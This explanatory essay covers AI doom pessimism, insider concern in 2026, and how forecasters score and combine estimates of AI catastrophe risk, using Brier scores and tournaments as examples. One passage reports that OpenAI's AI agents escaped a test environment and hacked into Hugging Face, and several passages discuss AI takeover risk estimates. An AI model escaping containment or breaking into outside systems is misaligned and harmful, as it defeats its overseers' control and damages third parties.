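In 2022, a LessWrong writer who goes by Valentine argued that some members of the community were addicted to dread, and he advised them to get sober. In his account, people carry distress that has nothing to do with AI, and frantic thinking about the end of the world gives them a reason for it and distracts them from feeling it. The thinking then produces more dread, so they need to do more of it.

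This resembles the theory that rumination can become a habit. But Valentine was drawing on his own experience, and critics said he had generalised too far. One added that people still sorting out their emotions have done most of the good work in history. Valentine later said he hadn't meant that people should deal with their traumas first.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* recounts how the writer's parents said that every generation had its own terror of the end of the world. In their youth, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. The essay suggests 2028 as a time to stop and reconsider. Choosing a date in advance is sensible because it makes it harder to keep pushing back the predicted catastrophe without noticing. How much people should be reassured if 2028 arrives without a disaster depends on what they had expected. Someone who had put a 90 per cent chance on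 disaster by then should change their mind drastically, while someone who had said 10 per cent would have learned very little.

### Insiders in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who read Yudkowsky's bleak arguments in 2022, found them frightening and intellectually convincing, and did little about it. The danger began to feel real to this person only after the break-in.

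A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, almost half of them from Anthropic employees. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures a few days later.

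The signatories disagreed with one another, as The Decoder noted, and not all were pessimists. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid of all paths I see" that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. He doubted the world would manage one in time, but signed because showing broad agreement seemed a useful step.

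Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him saying then that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In November he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them, and he thought this was reasonably likely to kill many people.

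Christiano gave several figures for the risk, covering different periods and conditions. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) reports that Christiano called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Like Vera's 95 per cent, this figure assumes that nobody steps in. A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

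He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die. Wells's subtitle turned this into "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because the most likely cause of death can still be less likely than not. Heart disease, for example, is the most common cause of death in the United States but causes only about a fifth of deaths.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that besides giving these estimates, Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people shared this view, but he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

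Later that month, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is enough to show that employees disagreed but not how many were on each side.

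### Did pessimism lead to withdrawal?

Among people whose views are on record, high pessimism has mostly gone with more activity. They founded campaigns, signed the statement, argued with their managers or, like Christiano, took a job at a company they had criticised. Jacob Coxon resigned, but used his resignation to warn the public. The nearest thing to withdrawal is the Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February, though that departure was also public.

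The record overrepresents people who stayed active, since an engineer who lost hope and took a job at a bank would not have written a post about it. Employees' activity, unlike Vera's, is also ambiguous, because most of those who signed went back to building the systems that worried them. Fortune (2026) quotes the claim that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which suggests that concern alone does not make people stop. Very well-paid employees also have a financial reason to believe they do more good inside the companies than outside, though they may be right.

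Even so, insiders have better grounds than the public for thinking they can affect the outcome. Researchers can look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers, and insiders have access to the people who decide. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its own model training, as Sam Altman recounted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few people in one company could do that within days, while a voter with the same fear may have to wait two years for an election.

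Several employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and Nolan's experts said that no single company could credibly slow down alone. Many insiders are therefore fatalistic about their own employer but hopeful that companies can act together.

People who work on AI risk also have colleagues who share their worry. Few voters who think extinction is likely treat AI as a top issue, so a frightened voter may know nobody else who finds it urgent. An Anthropic employee could find 532 colleagues on the list. Such company could turn into co-rumination, in which friends keep going over the same troubles, but a list of names also shows people that others want the same thing, which they need to know before they act. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people in every laboratory, in China as well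 as the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. The residents who would have signed Vera's petition, but stayed at home because they expected it to fail, lacked that information.

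## How do forecasters avoid too much gloom or too much hope?

Yudkowsky, Christiano and others who work on AI risk have read many of the same arguments, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Some of them must be too gloomy or too hopeful. Forecasters try to find out which way they err by putting numbers on their predictions and recording what happens. This works well when the answers come within a few years and the questions resemble earlier ones, but much less well for the catastrophes that worry people most.

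### Keeping score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster puts a 10 per cent chance on each of a hundred misfortunes. If about ten of them happen, she is well calibrated. If only two happen, she is too gloomy, and if thirty happen, she is too hopeful. A single misfortune can't show whether she is well calibrated, because events with a 10 per cent chance still happen about one time in ten.

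In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to turn such a record into one number. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose the river town receives warnings of 20 disasters over some years, such as a dam failure or a chemical spill, and 2 of them happen. Four residents each give the same probability every time.

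| Probability stated each time | Total from the 2 that happened | Total from the 18 that didn't | Brier score (total ÷ 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 | 18 × 0.01 = 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 18 × 0.81 = 14.58 | 0.73 |

The resident who says 10 per cent has the best score, because a tenth of the disasters they were forecasting happened. The one who says 0 scores only 0.01 worse, while the one who says 90 scores far worse than both. Someone who always states f for events that happen with frequency p scores (f − p)² worse than the calibrated forecaster, so the penalty for saying 0 is even smaller when disasters are rarer. If they happen 1 time in 1,000, it is one millionth, and a person can dismiss every rare catastrophe for decades and still have a record that looks excellent.

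The Brier score also ignores what mistakes cost. Suppose the council could prevent each of the 20 disasters for £1 million, and each would otherwise do £50 million of damage. If the council listens to the denier, it spends nothing and loses £100 million. If it listens to the calibrated resident, it spends £20 million, because a 10 per cent chance of losing £50 million justifies paying up to £5 million. The alarmist with the worst score would have given the same good advice. But if each precaution had cost £10 million, the alarmist would have had the council spend £200 million to avoid £100 million of damage. (Some forecasters prefer a logarithmic score, on which anyone who says 0 about something that then happens scores infinitely badly.)

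Good calibration alone isn't enough, either. The resident who gives every warning a 10 per cent chance can't tell the council which ones to take seriously. Someone who gave a 50 per cent chance to four of the warnings, including the two that came true, and 0 to the other sixteen would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.05.

Groups of forecasters are well calibrated on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but in some high-stakes areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

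### From base rate to forecast

In 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they put the most accurate 2 per cent of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams and won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Expertise mattered less than habits of mind, above all a willingness to revise their forecasts.

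A forecaster with these habits would begin estimating the town's flood risk with the base rate, which is how often ruinous floods have happened in comparable towns. Suppose 40 similar towns have kept records for 50 years and had 20 ruinous floods between them. That is one flood per hundred town-years, or just under a 10 per cent chance for a typical town over ten years, which is Tomas's figure.

The forecaster would then adjust for how this town differs. If towns with levees as low as this one flooded five times as often as the rest, the chance over ten years is about 40 per cent, and Tomas has been too hopeful. Vera, who says 95 per cent if the council does nothing, would have to explain what she knows that isn't in the records, such as a crack the engineer found last winter.

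New evidence should usually move a forecast a little at a time. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the news would be if the flood were coming than if it weren't. If a survey finds silt building up on the riverbed, and that is one and a half times as likely in towns that go on to flood as in towns that don't, odds of 2 to 3 (40 per cent) become even odds (50 per cent). In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed data from Tetlock and Mellers's tournament and found that people who revised often and by small amounts were more accurate than people who revised rarely and by a lot. Someone who jumps from 10 to 80 per cent after one headline has probably overlooked the chance that it would have appeared even if no flood were coming.

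Combining forecasts also helps, because some people are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and their errors partly cancel. But the forecasters have to be reasonably good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a match on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and 274 AI bots. A team of the ten best bots finished almost level with the professionals, 0.26 points behind per question. A team of all the bots finished 12 points behind.

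Finally, the forecaster states separately what she expects if nothing changes and what she expects if people act, as Vera does when she gives 95 per cent without a higher levee and 20 per cent with one. These conditional forecasts are harder to make than they look. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The answer might well be yes, but only because a bad economy in 2026 would lead voters to choose the Democrats and would last into 2027. The forecast could be accurate without showing whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

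The same thing could happen with levees. Councils raise them when engineers are worried about flooding, so towns with newly raised levees might flood more often than other towns, and a careless reader would conclude that levees cause floods. To learn what a levee does, the forecaster has to compare towns that faced about the same danger. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, plans to test whether AI systems can distinguish the effect of an action from the danger that prompted it. The test uses a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

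### "It won't happen to me"

People who are too gloomy about the world are often too hopeful about themselves. Psychologists call this excessive hope about oneself optimism bias. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, American students on average thought themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as an early heart attack. Some of this optimism may be accurate. If a few reckless drivers cause most crashes, most drivers are right to think they are safer than average. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that statistical effects could produce much of the apparent bias even in people who judged their own chances fairly.

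The evidence about projects is harder to dismiss. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how he and some colleagues set out to write a school textbook and privately guessed how long it would take. Their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked the group's curriculum expert what had happened to similar teams. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this all along but had still guessed about two years, like everyone else.

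The same person can be too gloomy about the world and too hopeful about his own life. A resident who thinks civilisation is collapsing may also let his flood insurance lapse because his own street has always been fine, and neither belief will get him to go to the council meeting. Base rates correct both errors, provided people apply them to themselves as well as to the world. Vera could check how often petitions like hers have succeeded in other towns before she tells her volunteers that the council will vote by spring. Dora, who gave up after three refusals, could look up the council's record and find that it grants one in three small requests.

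### Five metals

People often try to settle arguments between gloom and hope by citing a bet between the economist Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper, and Ehrlich thought a growing population would make them scarce. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and his colleagues bought, on paper, $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price over the next ten years, and Ehrlich would pay any fall. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, the largest increase in any decade until then, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

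Many writers have treated Paul Ehrlich's lost bet with Julian Simon on metal prices as proof that scarcity is nothing to worry about. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of them, along with 59.5 per cent of the 25-year periods. The decade he bet on was among the fifteen worst for his side.

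These figures exaggerate how strong Ehrlich's position was. A bet starting in 1950 and one starting in 1951 share nine years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. An earlier analysis of ten non-overlapping decades, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins and would also have won a bet over the whole century. The end date matters too, because metal prices rose sharply after 2000 and the last decade in the data was Ehrlich's best. A well-informed forecaster in 1980 would probably have given each man a roughly even chance of winning, so the result of one bet is very weak evidence about who understood the world better.

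What people bet on also matters. When Simon offered a rematch, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, carbon dioxide, cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, and would have lost on 11 of the 15. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply, and *Truth Serum* shows that he would have won on those. Many environmental conditions got worse in those years while people lived longer and ate more, so each man could have kept an impressive record by choosing his own questions.

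Simon's optimism did once prove wrong by his own standard. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor that the real price of timber would fall over five years, and he paid early, the following year, because he could see it wouldn't.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). From June to October they answered 172 questions, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

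The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, at 20 per cent and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 3 per cent chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 2.1 and 0.38 per cent.

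Four months of discussion moved neither side much. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, since each side heard the other's best arguments. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because the results would come too late to embarrass them. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

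Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. They exchanged written comments instead of talking, some waited more than a week for a reply, and one said that the others' notes were hasty and hard to read. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on preventing extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People already persuaded by the arguments were probably more likely to take part as experts on existential risk.

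People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This may be because a shared cause, such as bad government, could raise all three risks, or because some people take a darker view of any danger. The wording of the question also matters, at least for the public. In a separate survey, people's extinction estimates were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they asked for a percentage. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would have been less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but nobody had checked this.

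In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two extremes of the debate about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled soon and whose answers might change somebody's mind.

### Slow to see AI coming

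By September 2025 the tournament organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports the advice to combine forecasts.

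Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, so their Brier scores on this question would be 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

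The forecasters had expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The forecasters expected a slow-moving field to speed up and a fast-moving one to slow down, and neither general gloom nor general hope can explain both mistakes.

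Individual participants did no better than two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who deny that a catastrophe is coming have the same advantage, because they are usually right until it happens. The no-change rule would have correctly predicted no nuclear attacks in every year before 1945, and would have been wrong that year.

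A sound base rate can mislead in the same way when conditions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median answer was 10 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by 2040. Sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That is about 4 per cent a year, or 8 per cent over two years, so the experts, at 10 per cent, made almost no allowance for AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the problems that year, a forecast that Alexander considers too low.

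Not every forecast about AI has been too low. Epoch AI compared people's forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that the median was about right on two benchmarks, including a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 per cent forecast, 40.7 per cent achieved). It was fairly close on two others and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. These forecasts were made a year or less ahead, whereas the tournament's were made about three years ahead. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

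### The newest estimates

Since then, forecasters have been raising their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts LEAP's panel made in the summer of 2025 with those the same people made the following spring. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

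These forecasts may also be too cautious. The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete four times out of five by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. One model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Revising a forecast in small steps is good practice only if the revisions sometimes change direction. A forecaster who has had to raise her estimate of AI progress every year should raise it further now, until next year's news is as likely to make her lower it as raise it. Likewise, someone who has postponed a predicted collapse five times should expect to postpone it again, and so should choose a later date now.

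Forecasts of catastrophe weren't necessarily too low by the same amount. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction when they assumed that AI would match human abilities, or transform the world about as much, by 2070. Four times 0.38 per cent is about 1.5 per cent, half of the experts' 3 per cent, so learning that AI is advancing quickly would have closed only part of the gap. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about what happens once very capable AI exists.

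The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how LEAP asked about catastrophe directly in the spring of 2026. That September the institute also published estimates from AI systems in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, which gives the median of four leading models. Each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers.

| Median forecast | Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | Any catastrophe, by 2100 |
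|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | 12% | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 12.3% | 19% |

The experts surveyed in 2022 and 2026 were different people, and LEAP's 2026 panel includes many economists and think-tank staff, so the fall in the estimated risk from 12 to 5 per cent doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The 2026 estimates from experts and models are closer together in the medium term, at 2 per cent and 6 per cent respectively by 2050. The institute also contrasts the experts' estimates with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the risk at 25 per cent.

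It is hard to say whether the models' figures deserve more trust than the experts'. The institute reported in July 2026 that an AI model had matched superforecasters on its standard test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus match, which used current human forecasters, also ended in a near tie. Both comparisons, however, used ordinary questions whose answers were soon known. The models also draw on what people have written about AI risk, possibly including the earlier tournament's results, so their near-agreement with the experts of 2022 is not independent confirmation. The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 also varied, from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

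### Forecasts nobody can score

Scoring forecasts of human extinction favours people who say there is no risk, however large the risk really is. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to work out the scores. If it survives to 2100, a forecast of 0 per cent will get a perfect score of 0, the superforecasters' 1 per cent will score 0.0001, and the experts' 6 per cent will score 0.0036.

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can be scored, but years without one provide little evidence of how likely they are. If the superforecasters' estimate of 9 per cent and the experts' estimate of 20 per cent were each spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be about 98 per cent under the first estimate and about 94 per cent under the second.

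The tournament's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of every long-term risk, so the best short-range forecasters were neither gloomier nor more hopeful about 2100 than the worst. Many of the superforecasters had earned the name on questions that resolved within two years, and Tetlock doubted that forecasts over much longer periods would be useful. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030 and 2050.

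Because the correct answers were not available, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as a substitute test. Those who did this best rated every catastrophe less likely than the others did. Understanding how other people think may well go with good judgement, but a participant who is good at guessing the majority view might simply share it, and the majority were wrong about AI.

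These limits apply to hopeful forecasters as much as to gloomy ones. Nobody has a long record of forecasting human extinction, so estimates of 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent both rest mostly on arguments. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict events that are rare or have never happened.

### Two numbers instead of one

A calibrated forecast can still be very gloomy. If Vera's 80 per cent is well calibrated, on average four in five towns like hers, with similar councils and campaigners, will flood. She can't tell in advance whether hers will be the one that stays dry, and what she does this year may help decide it. Her figure would support fatalism only if she agreed with Tomas that the levee makes no difference.

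Forecasters of AI risk sometimes report two numbers, one if nobody acts and one if people do. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether chatbots could help people start epidemics. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. If AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. If developers also put strong safeguards on their models and governments made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4 per cent. A newspaper could truthfully report only the fivefold increase, and its readers might despair, although the same experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

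Forecasts often leave out how far a particular action would lower the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also uses models to estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when the models assumed fast progress over the next six months. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the institute on a pilot in which 8 specialists and 10 superforecasters forecast what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development. Estimates like these help people prepare. But faster progress is partly a matter of choice, and a voter or minister would also need to know how far a particular law would lower the risk.

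Stating both numbers also protects the forecaster. Suppose Vera announces only her overall forecast of 80 per cent, and it alarms the council into raising the levee. After ten years without a flood she scores 0.64, much worse than if she had said 50 per cent, because people listened to her. If she had announced 95 per cent without the levee and 20 per cent with it, only the second forecast would be scored, and she would get 0.04. A sceptic could still object that the river might not have flooded anyway. To answer, she would need records from similar towns that did not raise their levees.

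How people react to an accurate figure depends on what they believed before. In Malawi, learning the true risk of HIV made most people slightly less careful and the most fatalistic people much more careful. If the same holds for other dangers, an accurate estimate of 20 per cent may alarm someone who had assumed the risk was zero and give someone who had assumed it was 100 per cent a reason to get involved.
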